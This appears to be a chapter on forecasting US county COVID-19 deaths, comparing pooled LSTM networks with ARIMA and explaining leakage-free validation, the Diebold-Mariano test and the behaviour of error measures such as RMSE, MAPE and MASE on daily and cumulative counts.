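A pooled model uses the same weights for every county but keeps a separate hidden state for each one. To forecast Queens, the network runs over Queens's own recent data with weights learned from the whole country. Pooling 34 examples from each of 3,143 counties gives about 107,000 training examples. Outbreaks also started at different times, so the steep rise in New York in March can help the model forecast a county where the virus arrived in April.

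Hewamalage and colleagues tested pooled networks on data from forecasting competitions. They also included a pooled linear regression, which predicts each value from earlier ones using a single set of coefficients for all series. The regression has no recurrent memory, so comparing it with the LSTMs helps separate the effect of pooling from the effect of memory. The table gives the average percentage error on three sets of monthly series. The last column gives the range over twelve LSTM versions, all trained on data with the seasonal pattern removed.

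| Data set | Series | Observations per series | ARIMA | Pooled linear regression | Pooled LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016 | 72 | 22–108 | 11.70 | 12.89 | 10.23–11.58 |
| M3 | 1,428 | 48–126 | 14.25 | 14.36 | 14.19–14.77 |
| M4 | 48,000 | 42–2,794 | 13.08 | 13.75 | 13.39–14.23 |

All twelve LSTMs beat ARIMA on the smallest data set, where two thirds of the series were artificial, but only one beat it on M3 and none did on M4. The pooled linear regression did worse than ARIMA on all three. Pooling therefore does not always help, and its value depends on how similar the series are. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) warns that training one network on dissimilar series can reduce its accuracy. Grouping similar series before training improved the forecasts in many of its tests, but the death curves of early 2020 are nearly empty and give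 little basis for grouping.

The counties are also far from independent examples, because they all went through the same national wave, with school closures, stay-at-home orders and wider testing arriving at around the same time. If the errors of any two counties have a correlation of ρ, an average over N counties is only as precise as an average over N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. For N = 3,143 and ρ = 0.1, that is about ten independent counties.

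This formula applies to a simple average, and a network can learn some things from differences between counties. But including more counties would not add data on events that had not yet happened. By 5 May 2020 no county had been through a second wave, and few had completed a first. The training data from those weeks contained almost no evidence of what happens after restrictions end.

Inputs that change everywhere at once can make forecasts worse. Mobility fell across the country in the second half of March, while daily deaths kept rising for several weeks. A network trained on this period can learn that low mobility goes with rising deaths, and then forecast a decline in deaths just as people start to move around again. Including the date as an input poses a similar risk, because the network can use it to memorise the national curve.

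### The design of DWLSTM

Fazeli and colleagues' pooled network, the Double Window LSTM (DWLSTM), separates inputs that change over time from fixed features of a county. The changing inputs include Google's mobility reports, hospitalisations, influenza activity and a short stretch of the county's epidemic history. The fixed features include income, commuting habits, diabetes rates and the 2016 presidential vote.

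The changing inputs first pass through a projection, a layer that replaces each day's list of inputs with a shorter list of weighted sums. This reduces redundancy among inputs such as the six mobility categories, which largely rise and fall together. An LSTM then processes the shortened lists one day at a time, producing an output for each. A second projection condenses the fixed features. The network attaches the result to each LSTM output and passes the combined list to a regression layer, which computes the forecast.

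Fazeli and colleagues' description omits the layer sizes and does not explain exactly how the LSTM's outputs correspond to forecast days. If each output gives the forecast for one day, in order, the forecast for tomorrow uses only the oldest day in the input window, because the LSTM has not yet read the rest. This problem does not arise if the regression layer receives all the outputs together. Anyone rebuilding the network would need to check the published code to see how it maps outputs to days.

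Fixed features let a pooled network treat Manhattan and rural Montana differently, but they have the same values in every example from a county, so more days of data add no new combinations of them. The network must learn their effects from at most 3,143 distinct profiles, only a few of which belong to counties with large outbreaks. The features are also numerous. Fazeli and colleagues needed 55 principal components (uncorrelated combinations of the inputs) to retain 98 percent of the variation in their data. With so many features, a network can recognise individual counties and memorise their curves.

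They argue that the design suits places where past counts are unreliable, because it needs only a short history to make a forecast. This is true only of the inputs, because training compares the network's forecasts with the reported counts, and any faults in those counts affect the weights.

DWLSTM's training loss is a weighted mean squared error plus a penalty on large network weights. Squared error already gives large counties more influence. If a county has 100 deaths a day and the forecast is 10 percent too low, the squared error is 100, the same as the total from 100 small counties that each had one death when the forecast was zero. The loss also gives extra weight to periods with large values, using thresholds that Fazeli and colleagues chose by experiment before training.

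The weighting makes the network fit steep rises in the worst-hit counties more closely. These rises matter most to hospitals and also contribute most to the RMSE. Forecasts elsewhere are likely to be worse. If the extra weight depends on the outcome, it also raises uncertain forecasts. For example, if a certain pattern of inputs is followed by no deaths 90 percent of the time and by ten deaths the other 10 percent, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 1. If the ten-death outcomes count five times as much, the best forecast under the weighted loss is (0.1 × 5 × 10)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 5), or about 3.6. A network trained this way can get a good RMSE and still predict too many deaths in counties with few deaths.

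The network also had few large outbreaks to learn from. Without the New York counties, both DWLSTM and ARIMA tended to underestimate rising counts, which Fazeli and colleagues attribute to the small number of such rises left in the data. They also recommend shorter prediction windows when data are limited, because DWLSTM's errors on cumulative deaths grew as they lengthened the window from 10 days to 20. But longer forecasts are generally harder, so this result does not show that the shorter window made better use of the data.

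### Simulated epidemics and the Maine study

Doe, Seekins and colleagues at the University of Maine tried two very different networks in *Adaptive County Level COVID-19 Forecast Models* (2020). With each network, they made one forecast of confirmed cases in every county for 18 to 31 May 2020, using Johns Hopkins data up to 17 May. The results therefore cover only those two weeks.

Their first network adapted TDEFSI, a forecaster designed for influenza. Two of TDEFSI's three versions need data from earlier seasons, which a new disease does not have, so they used the third. It takes the logarithm of the national count as input and produces forecasts for the country and every county. It has two LSTM layers of 128 units each, a layer of 256 units, and an output layer with 257 weights for each of 3,141 outputs. The network has 1,038,405 parameters, over three quarters of them in the output layer.

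A few months of real counts were too little data to train a network of this size, so Doe and colleagues trained it entirely on 1,024 simulated epidemics. They used an SEIR model, which divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. They added travel between counties, with more between large and nearby ones, and made the virus spread faster where population density was higher.

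The second network, CLEIR-Net, was much smaller and was trained on real counts. An LSTM takes the national case total and the number of days since the first US case, and summarises the state of the epidemic in a few numbers. A linear layer converts these into one value for each county. A small network shared by all counties then combines that value with the county's location, population and density to predict the county's new cases each day. The forecast adds these increases to the county's latest total.

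Doe and colleagues trained CLEIR-Net in 20 randomly chosen configurations and also averaged the 20 forecasts into an ensemble. The table gives the mean squared errors over the 14 days, and its third column gives their square roots, in cases per county.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Square root | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 108,276 | 329 | none |
| CLEIR-Net, average of 20 | 69,870 | 264 | – |
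| CLEIR-Net, best of 20 | 70,905 | 266 | 10,945 |
| CLEIR-Net, median | 75,707 | 275 | 35,847 |
| CLEIR-Net, worst of 20 | 188,677 | 434 | 24,923 |
| Adapted TDEFSI, best version | 11,495,507 | 3,391 | 1,038,405 |
| Adapted TDEFSI, worst version | 18,950,460 | 4,353 | 1,038,405 |

The adapted TDEFSI model fitted the simulated epidemics closely but forecast very poorly. Even the best version, which penalized negative forecasts and county forecasts that did not add up to the national one, had a mean squared error over 100 times that of the naive forecast. The model's size may not explain this, because TDEFSI and CLEIR-Net differed in training data as well as size.

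The simulations are a likely cause. Transmission rates stayed constant within each one, so none of the 1,024 epidemics included a lockdown. Infections also began all over the country, roughly in proportion to population, whereas the real epidemic was concentrated in a few areas at first. One version of the network beat the naive forecast of the national total from the fifth day on, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in distributing cases among the counties.

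More realistic simulations can work much better. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) got accurate state-level COVID-19 forecasts from a network trained only on simulated outbreaks with changing transmission rates, underreporting and reporting delays. *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading* (2025) proposes training on simulations first and then adjusting the network with data from the new outbreak. Doe and colleagues did not take this second step with TDEFSI.

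CLEIR-Net's ensemble had a mean squared error 35 percent below the naive forecast's, which corresponds to a root mean squared error 20 percent lower. It also did slightly better than the best single configuration, which nobody could have identified before the test. The worst configuration did clearly worse than the naive forecast, so a researcher who trained just one network could have concluded that the naive forecast was better. A configuration's size had no clear relationship to its error.

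But the naive forecast was a weak baseline because it repeated each county's cumulative total from 17 May, and so predicted no new cases for two weeks. Doe and colleagues did not test CLEIR-Net against a repeated daily count or an ARIMA model.

CLEIR-Net did best, relative to the naive forecast, in New York, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Connecticut, where the curve was beginning to flatten. It did poorly in small or isolated places such as Hawaii, and in Arkansas and Wisconsin, where cases were accelerating. (Montana appears among the poorly predicted states in the text but as the median state in the abstract.) The design helps explain this pattern, because the network has no direct way to detect that a county is departing from the national trend. It starts from the county's latest total, but the increases it predicts depend on the national total, the date, fixed features and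 weights learned earlier, not on the county's own recent growth.

The two validation examples, which started on 3 and 4 May, could not reveal this problem either, because their target days almost entirely overlapped with those of the last training examples.

In a separate seven-day experiment, Doe and colleagues changed only the loss function. Trained on ordinary squared error, CLEIR-Net had a mean squared error of 14,191, against 34,190 for the naive forecast. But its mean absolute error was slightly worse, at 30.9 cases against 28.9, and its squared error on a log scale, where small counties matter as much as large ones, was about 31 times the naive forecast's. Training on the log-scale error instead made CLEIR-Net slightly better than the naive forecast on all three measures, but its mean squared error rose to 34,102, almost the same as predicting no new cases.

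The main forecasts used county weights that fell with the logarithm of population, the opposite of DWLSTM's approach. The adjustment was mild, as a county of ten million people got a little over half the weight of a county of ten thousand, while its squared errors could easily be thousands of times larger.

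## Splitting the data so that the test is a real forecast

Doe and colleagues scored their main forecasts on a single fortnight in May 2020, and their networks might have ranked differently in April. A rolling-origin test repeats the comparison from several dates. The forecast origin is the last day whose data the models may use. The researcher fits both models to the counts up to that day, forecasts the next ten days and scores the forecasts, then moves the origin forward and starts again.

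### Three test windows in 66 days

A ten-day forecast needs ten later days to score it, so with counts from 1 March to 5 May the last possible origin is 25 April. If the models need at least 30 days of training data, the first is 30 March. That makes 27 possible origins, but only three test windows fit without overlapping:

| Training data | Days of training | Test window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March – 5 April | 36 | 6–15 April |
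| 1 March – 15 April | 46 | 16–25 April |
| 1 March – 25 April | 56 | 26 April – 5 May |

With 15-day forecasts there is room for only two.

Using all 27 origins gives more forecasts to score, but neighbouring windows share nine of their ten days, so one reporting backlog can affect ten windows. Weekly origins on 4, 11, 18 and 25 April reduce the overlap to three days. But all four are Saturdays, so the one-day forecast is always for a Sunday, when counties reported few deaths. The origins in the table fall on three different weekdays.

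Some windows are also harder to forecast than others. On 14 April, the ninth day of the first window, New York City added 3,778 probable deaths to its count, a jump no model could have predicted. By the second window the jump is in the training data, where it can mislead any model that extends recent growth. An average over the three windows hides these differences, so a study should also report the error for each window.

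The training data in the table always start on 1 March. *Forecasting* (2020) calls this an expanding window and contrasts it with a sliding window of fixed length. A sliding window of 36 days would drop 1–20 March by the third test. This matters little in counties with no cases yet, but it removes the start of New York's outbreak. Researchers must also decide whether to refit the models at each origin or only feed them newer counts. Tashman, whose guide to out-of-sample tests covers both choices, argued that studies were hard to replicate because forecasters had not formally analysed such details. The comparison is unfair to the network if ARIMA gets new coefficients at every origin while the network keeps its weights from 5 April.

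### Folds made of dates

K-fold validation, which Fazeli and colleagues used, divides the data into k parts. The researcher trains a model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this with a new model until every part has been the test set once.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proved that if models train only on days before the test, the share of days in the smallest training set plus the share covered by test windows can be at most 1, so a larger minimum training set leaves fewer days for testing. The three windows above reach this limit, with shares of 36/66 and 30/66. Five folds exceed it, at 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, because four of the five models train on days after those they predict. With five folds, a network tested on county data from early April would train on late April and learn how the steep rises ended.

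Assigning days to folds at random makes this worse. Li generated 3,000 days of random noise and used a simple model to predict the sum of the next 20 values. These sums are unpredictable, but the sums for two successive days share 19 of their 20 terms. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 with five random folds and 0.004 with five unbroken blocks of days. Seven-day averages of county counts overlap in the same way, so random folds are especially misleading for them.

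Leaving a gap between training and test days reduces this effect. When Li removed the six days on either side of each test day, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.04. But the model can still learn about a lasting change, such as a lockdown, from any later training data. Gaps also reduce the amount of training data. If the county series is split into five folds of about 13 days each, a ten-day gap on each side of the middle fold removes 20 of the other 53 days.

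An LSTM can also leak information because it trains on overlapping windows. If the researcher cuts the series into windows before dividing it into training and test sets, training windows near the boundary share days with test windows. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on 1,462 daily temperature readings, training an LSTM ten times in each set-up. With ten folds, cutting the windows first lowered the root mean square error (RMSE) by up to 20.5 percent. With a single split that kept the last fifth of the data for testing, it changed the RMSE by less than 3 percent in either direction.

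The 20.5 percent may understate the benefit of training on future data, because even the runs that Albelali and Ahmed call clean trained on blocks after the test block. Their results are also erratic. With ten folds and the windows cut before the data were split, forecasts two steps ahead had a lower error than forecasts one step ahead, which is hard to explain.

### Folds made of counties

A researcher can instead train the network on four fifths of the counties and test it on the rest. If the data from the training counties cover the test dates, the network learns how the national wave moved then. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, call this trend leakage.

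Suppose deaths have been growing by 5 percent a day and then level off everywhere on the first test day. If a model continues the growth, its forecast is 63 percent too high by day ten. A network trained on other counties' data from those ten days can forecast the levelling-off, particularly if its inputs include the date or the national total. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from finance. A model trained on Germany's DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash can reproduce the crash in the American S&P 500, even if it never trained on that index.

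A local ARIMA model normally doesn't benefit from either kind of fold, because the researcher fits it only to one county's counts up to the forecast date. K-fold validation can therefore increase the network's measured lead over ARIMA even if the network's real forecasts are no better.

Cerqua and colleagues estimated the effect of leakage using annual data on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. They predicted which counties' income per person would fall, and scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, random forests averaged 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it. The leaky group included models that used same-year predictors, so this gap does not measure the effect of the split alone. Still, the gap was much larger in 2009 than over the whole period, when the averages were 0.759 and 0.708. An epidemic's first wave is likewise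 a shock that earlier data give no sign of.

### When cross-validation is defensible

In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that ordinary k-fold validation works for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. If a model's lagged values capture all the dependence between days, the rest of each day's count is independent noise, so training on later days reveals nothing about it. In their experiments, k-fold validation did better than holding out the end of the series because it used more data. Models of county counts rarely meet these conditions. A model with only two or three lags leaves the weekly reporting cycle in its errors, and a network with mobility or date inputs is not purely autoregressive.

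Folds made of counties are appropriate for filling in missing counts, rather than for forecasting. For example, Johns Hopkins had no county figures for Rhode Island, and a model could estimate them from other states' figures for the same dates. Cerqua and colleagues recommend splitting by county for such problems, or by state if neighbouring counties are very similar, and splitting by time for forecasts.

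The data can also be split by county and time together, training on the past of some counties and testing on the future of others. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compared this with splitting by time alone, using ten neural network designs on 11 data sets. The combined split led to better choices of model when 30 percent of the series were new at test time, but splitting by time did best when all the series were already in the training data. In that case, the models selected by the time split had an average scaled error of 0.849, against 0.859 to 0.871 for the alternatives. The set of US counties is fixed, so a time split suits county forecasts better.

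### Data as they stood on the forecast date

Health departments revised their figures for weeks, so a file downloaded in July contains information that nobody had in April. For example, if a compiler later spread New York City's probable deaths back over the days when they occurred, a model trained on the revised file with a forecast origin of 13 April would use deaths that the city did not announce until the 14th. A vintage is a copy of the data as they stood on a given date. In a strict test, the researcher trains the models on the vintage from the forecast origin and scores them against a later vintage, once the figures have settled.

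For *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) saved weekly copies of state-level COVID-19 data and studied the revisions from June to December 2020. The first published death figures differed from the final ones by 5 percent on average and took about three weeks to settle. Other signals, such as hospitalisations, tests and mobility, often changed far more. For at least half of the signals, the average revision was 32 percent or more. Scoring forecasts against the first published deaths understated the mean absolute error by 9.6 deaths on average and by 22.6 in Texas.

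Revised data probably help a network more than an ARIMA model, because the network also uses these other signals. The problem may be small for county deaths alone, because Altieri and colleagues found revisions in few counties in the USAFacts series.

Publication delays also limit which data a forecast can use. If the mobility figures for 25 April came out on the 28th, a forecast made on the 25th cannot use them. Mobility data from the test window is also easy to include by accident when the whole data set is in one file.

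### Tuning and random seeds

Researchers should choose a model's settings without using the test days. For both ARIMA and the network, they can hold back the last ten days before the forecast origin for validation. They can also use those days to decide whether ARIMA should use logarithms or include a constant. Any thresholds in the loss function also have to come from the training days.

Choosing the best of many configurations by their error on the test days makes the winner look better than it is. Li puts the exaggeration at up to about √(2 ln N) standard errors for N configurations, or about 2.4 standard errors for 20. If chance typically moves each configuration's measured error by 5 percent (one standard error), the best of 20 equally good networks could appear about 12 percent better than it is.

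A network's error also depends on its random starting weights. In one of Albelali and Ahmed's set-ups without overlapping windows, the RMSE averaged 2.61 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.51. A network that beats ARIMA by 10 percent in one run there could easily lose in the next. A study should fix the number of random seeds in advance and report the average and spread, or combine the runs into one forecast. Reporting only the best seed favors the network, because its result is picked from several runs while ARIMA's comes from one.

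### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even with a clean split, one model may win by luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for this in 1995. For each forecast date t, it takes the difference between the two forecasts' losses, where the loss L might be the squared error:

d(t) = L(e1(t)) − L(e2(t))

DM = (average of d) / (standard error of that average)

If the forecasts are equally accurate on average, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

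The standard error has to allow for similar errors on successive dates. If each week's d correlates at 0.6 with the previous week's, and the correlation fades at the same rate over longer gaps, 15 weeks contain about as much information as four independent ones. The test also assumes that the average and spread of d stay constant, which is doubtful while an epidemic is growing. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, recommends plotting d to check this.

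Diebold also warns that the test compares forecasts, not models. He prefers to choose between models using methods that draw on the full sample, such as information criteria. These are hard to apply to a network with thousands of weights trained with early stopping. He accepts that out-of-sample tests can show which method forecast better in a particular period, which is what a county comparison can realistically establish.

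With county data, the researcher should average d over all counties at each origin and then test those averages. Counties share a common wave, so treating all 3,143 as independent would make trivial differences look significant. But the three windows from spring 2020 give only three averages. With so few values, an ordinary t-test needs a t-statistic above 4.3 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so it could not confirm a modest advantage for either model.

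### COVID-19 death forecasts against a simple curve

In *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2020) applied the Diebold-Mariano test to forecasts that eight teams submitted to the CDC between 18 May and 24 August 2020. They also tested the CDC's ensemble, an average of the available forecasts. The target was cumulative US deaths one to four weeks ahead. Their benchmark was a quadratic curve fitted to the last five weekly totals.

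The significance tests used critical values designed for small samples because there were only 15 forecasts per horizon. With the main estimate of the standard error, a test statistic is significant at the 5 percent level if it is beyond about ±2.57, instead of the usual ±1.96. Positive values in the table mean that the forecaster had a lower squared error than the curve.

| Forecaster | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
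|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC ensemble | −1.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Columbia | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Johns Hopkins | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Los Alamos | −2.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| MIT | −2.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Northeastern | −1.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| UCLA | −2.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| UMass Amherst | −2.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Youyang Gu | −2.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

(The UCLA entry is a modified SEIR model, not DWLSTM.)

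At one week ahead, every forecaster did worse than the quadratic curve, two of them significantly. At two weeks, no difference was significant. At three and four weeks, the ensemble and three teams did significantly better than the curve, partly because a quadratic curve forecasts poorly that far ahead. The curve's four-week errors had a standard deviation of 8,886 deaths, compared with 2,880 for the ensemble. With a loss that penalised underprediction more heavily, no difference was significant at the 5 percent level at any horizon.

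Many county forecasts look ten days ahead, which is within the one-to-two-week range where none of these teams significantly beat the curve. Smaller areas were even harder to forecast, and none of the teams beat the curve at any horizon in New York, Texas or California.

Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) extended the study, under the same title, to 40 weeks ending in March 2021. They tested the weeks before and after early November 2020 separately because the errors became much more variable. In the first 20 weeks, a deep-learning model from Georgia Tech significantly beat the curve at three and four weeks, but not at shorter horizons. In the second 20 weeks, no team or ensemble significantly beat it at any horizon. A method that does better in one wave may therefore not do better in the next.

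### Checklist for a fair test

- Choose the forecast origins before training, and report the error for each one.
- End all training data at the origin, including other counties' counts and the target days of every training window.
- Use the vintage from that date if one exists, and score against settled counts.
- Give both models the same history, and only inputs already published at the origin.
- Tune both models on earlier windows.
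- Run the network with several seeds and report the spread.
- Average the loss differences over counties before testing them across dates, and state how many independent dates there are.

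## Measuring error in daily and cumulative counts

Ten-day forecasts for 3,143 counties produce 31,430 errors in a single test window, and a results table usually reduces them to one or two numbers. The choice of error measure can change which model ranks first.

### The basic measures

Let y(t) be the reported count on test day t and f(t) the forecast. The error is e(t) = y(t) − f(t), which is positive when the forecast was too low. For n forecasts,

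RMSE = √[(e(1)² + … + e(n)²) / n]

Mean absolute error = (|e(1)| + … + |e(n)|) / n

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = 100 × (|e(1)|/y(1) + … + |e(n)|/y(n)) / n

The median absolute error is the middle value of the absolute errors in order of size.

RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. Ten errors of 1 have an RMSE and a mean absolute error of 1. One error of 10 and nine of 0 have the same mean absolute error, but an RMSE of 3.2 and a median absolute error of 0.

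Other measures compare a model with the naive forecast. Theil's U2 divides the model's RMSE by the naive forecast's, so a value below 1 means the model did better. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) proposed the relative absolute error, which divides the model's absolute error by the naive forecast's for each forecast. If the model forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the outcome is 115, the relative absolute error is 5/10, or 0.5. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the model's mean absolute error by the naive forecast's mean absolute one-day error in the training data.

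### Counts near zero

Suppose a county reports five deaths on one of ten test days and none on the other nine. It also reported none on the last training day, so the naive forecast is zero.

| Measure | Naive forecast, 0 a day | Forecast of 0.5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Median absolute error | 0 | 0.5 |
| MAPE | undefined | undefined |
| Error in the ten-day total | 5 | 0 |

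The forecast of 0.5 a day gets the total exactly right, but its mean and median absolute errors are higher. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error is lowest when it equals their median. In a county with no deaths on most days, the median is zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error.

A network trained on squared error, as DWLSTM was, is therefore at a disadvantage when scored on absolute error. An ARIMA model fitted to logarithms can be at a disadvantage when scored on squared error, because converting its forecast back to counts gives roughly the median instead of the mean. If the errors on the log scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13 percent higher than the median.

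MAPE is undefined on a day with no deaths. Some software skips such days, which in this example leaves only the day with five deaths. MAPE also favours low forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy point out that the error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100 percent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. If a county is equally likely to report one death or four, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is 1, although the average outcome is 2.5. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows more generally that forecasters can score better on such measures by being systematically optimistic or pessimistic.

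Relative absolute error divides by the naive forecast's error, so it is infinite or undefined whenever the naive forecast is exactly right, which happens every day in a county with no new deaths. Armstrong and Collopy replaced values below 0.01 with 0.01 and values above 10 with 10. Hyndman and Koehler tried a range of measures on three ordinary series with zeros or repeated values, and only MASE was never infinite or undefined.

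But even MASE can be misleading or undefined for county deaths. If a county reported one death in the middle of 56 training days, the naive forecast missed two of the 55 day-to-day changes by one death each, an average error of 0.036. A forecast that later misses a single death has a scaled error of 27.5 on that day. If the county had no deaths in training, MASE is undefined because its divisor is zero. It is safer to average the errors over all counties, then divide by the naive forecast's average error over the same counties.

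### How daily errors add up

A cumulative forecast normally starts from the last reported total and adds the forecast daily counts. The cumulative error on day h is then the running sum of the daily errors:

E(h) = e(1) + e(2) + … + e(h)

Suppose a model forecasts 12 deaths a day for four days. The table compares this with two possible outcomes.

| Day | Outcome A | Daily error | Cumulative error | Outcome B | Daily error | Cumulative error |
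|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | −3 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| RMSE | | 2.55 | 1.80 | | 2.00 | 5.48 |

In outcome A the errors cancel, so the cumulative RMSE is lower than the daily one. In outcome B every error has the same sign, and the cumulative RMSE is nearly three times the daily one.

Scoring the same forecasts on cumulative instead of daily counts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 12 people die on each of four days, one model forecasts 14, 10, 15 and 9, and the other forecasts 14 every day. The errors are those in the table with the signs changed. The constant forecast has a lower daily RMSE than the varying one (2.00 versus 2.55) but a higher cumulative RMSE (5.48 versus 1.80).

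Over ten days, a constant daily error of b gives a cumulative RMSE of 6.2b, while independent random errors with a standard deviation of b give only about 2.3b. Cumulative scores therefore mostly reflect whether the forecast had the right level, while daily scores also include considerable reporting noise. Ignoring the weekend dip in reported deaths raises a model's daily RMSE, but much of that error disappears from the cumulative count once the missing deaths are reported on Tuesday.

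The cumulative score also depends on when an error occurs. If a county unexpectedly reports a backlog of 50 deaths on one of ten days, and the forecast is otherwise perfect, the daily RMSE is 15.8 whichever day the backlog arrives. The cumulative RMSE is 50 if it arrives on the first day and 15.8 if it arrives on the last. Similarly, Altieri and colleagues noticed that when a county revised its deaths for one day, every later total up to the day of the revision changed too.

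Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the longest horizons can dominate an average score, especially for cumulative counts, and suggest looking at each horizon separately. If the daily error is constant over a ten-day forecast, the last three days contribute 64 percent of the total squared error in the cumulative count.

### Percentages of a growing total

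Percentage errors on cumulative counts look small because the total includes deaths that happened before the forecast. Suppose a county has had 1,000 deaths and reports 20 more a day. A forecast of 30 a day is 50 percent too high, but after ten days the forecast total is 1,300 and the actual total is 1,200, an error of 8 percent. Forecasting no further deaths would give an error of only 17 percent in the total over the same ten days.

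The percentage error also falls as the epidemic goes on. If the county had started with 5,000 deaths, the same forecast of 30 a day would have been off by less than 2 percent. A lower percentage error in May than in April may only mean that the totals had grown. Altieri and colleagues reported a median error of 8 percent at three days, but this is a percentage of the cumulative total, so the error in new deaths was probably a much larger percentage.

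### Training on one scale and scoring on another

A researcher can train a network on cumulative counts and convert its forecasts to daily counts for scoring, or do the reverse. In one experiment, Fazeli and colleagues trained on normalised cumulative deaths and scored on new daily deaths.

Training a network on cumulative totals can produce poor daily forecasts, which are the differences between successive totals. The first forecast total may not be consistent with the last reported one, and later totals may fall from one day to the next. If every forecast total is five too high, the daily forecast is five too high on the first day and correct afterwards. If the totals are alternately three too high and three too low, the daily forecasts are off by six after the first day. A results table therefore needs to state whether the model was trained on daily or cumulative counts, and which of the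 two was used to measure error.

Fitting a model to running totals can also greatly understate the uncertainty in its results. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested this with simulated epidemics. They used a model with random variation to generate 500 data sets of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted a version without random variation to each data set twice, once using weekly new cases and once using the running total.

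King and colleagues mainly estimated R0, the average number of people whom one case infects at the start of an epidemic. Their estimates were fairly accurate on average, whether they used counts of new cases or cumulative counts. But with cumulative counts, their 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25 percent of the time, and the fits greatly underestimated the reporting noise.

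Each cumulative total includes all earlier reports, so an error in one week's report carries into every later total. If the errors in successive reports are independent, the errors in the 20th and 21st totals have a correlation of 0.98, but ordinary fitting methods treat those totals as independent evidence. Summing the reports also smooths the curve, which makes the model appear to fit well.

King and colleagues then fitted models to data from the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Their forecast for Sierra Leone had a much narrower range when they used cumulative counts, though part of the difference came from using a model without random variation. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found a similar pattern in published studies. The median confidence interval for R0 was about 85 percent narrower in 11 models that used cumulative counts than in five that used separate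 counts for each period.

King and colleagues conclude that modellers should never fit models to cumulative data. For county forecasts, their results are a strong reason to distrust confidence ranges from such fits, but a weaker reason to distrust point forecasts, because the R0 estimates were about right on average. An ARIMA model with d = 1 or more avoids much of the problem even when given cumulative counts, because it differences them before estimating anything.

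### Averaging over counties

There are two common ways to combine the errors of N counties. The macro average is the mean of the county RMSEs. The micro average, or pooled RMSE, puts all the squared errors together before taking the root. If every county has the same number of test days,

Macro = (RMSE1 + … + RMSEN) / N

Micro = √[(RMSE1² + … + RMSEN²) / N]

For three counties with RMSEs of 1, 1 and 100, the macro average is 34 and the micro average is 57.7, and neither is close to any county's RMSE. When counties have equal numbers of test days, the micro average is never below the macro average, and a wide gap between them means that a few counties have most of the error.

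One large county can determine which model has the lower RMSE when errors are pooled across counties. Suppose model A has an RMSE of 100 in one big-city county and 1 in each of the other 3,142 counties, while model B has 130 in the big-city county and 0.5 in each of the others. Model A has the lower pooled RMSE, even though model B is more accurate in every county but one.

| | City | Other 3,142 counties | Macro | Micro |
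|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 1 | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| Model B | 130 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.37 |

Model B has half of model A's error in all but one county, but its micro-average error is still higher. The city alone contributes 76 percent of model A's squared error.

The M-competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series, and a 1986 paper declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. According to Armstrong and Collopy, Chatfield later found that five of the series had determined the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had made little difference.

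Armstrong and Collopy also measured how consistently each error measure ranked forecasting methods across different series. They ranked 11 to 13 methods on five separate samples of about 20 series each and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The average correlation was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE. The most reliable measure, at 0.70, was the percentage of series on which a method beat the naive forecast. In one-year-ahead forecasts, RMSE would have needed 170 series to be as reliable as this percentage was with 18.

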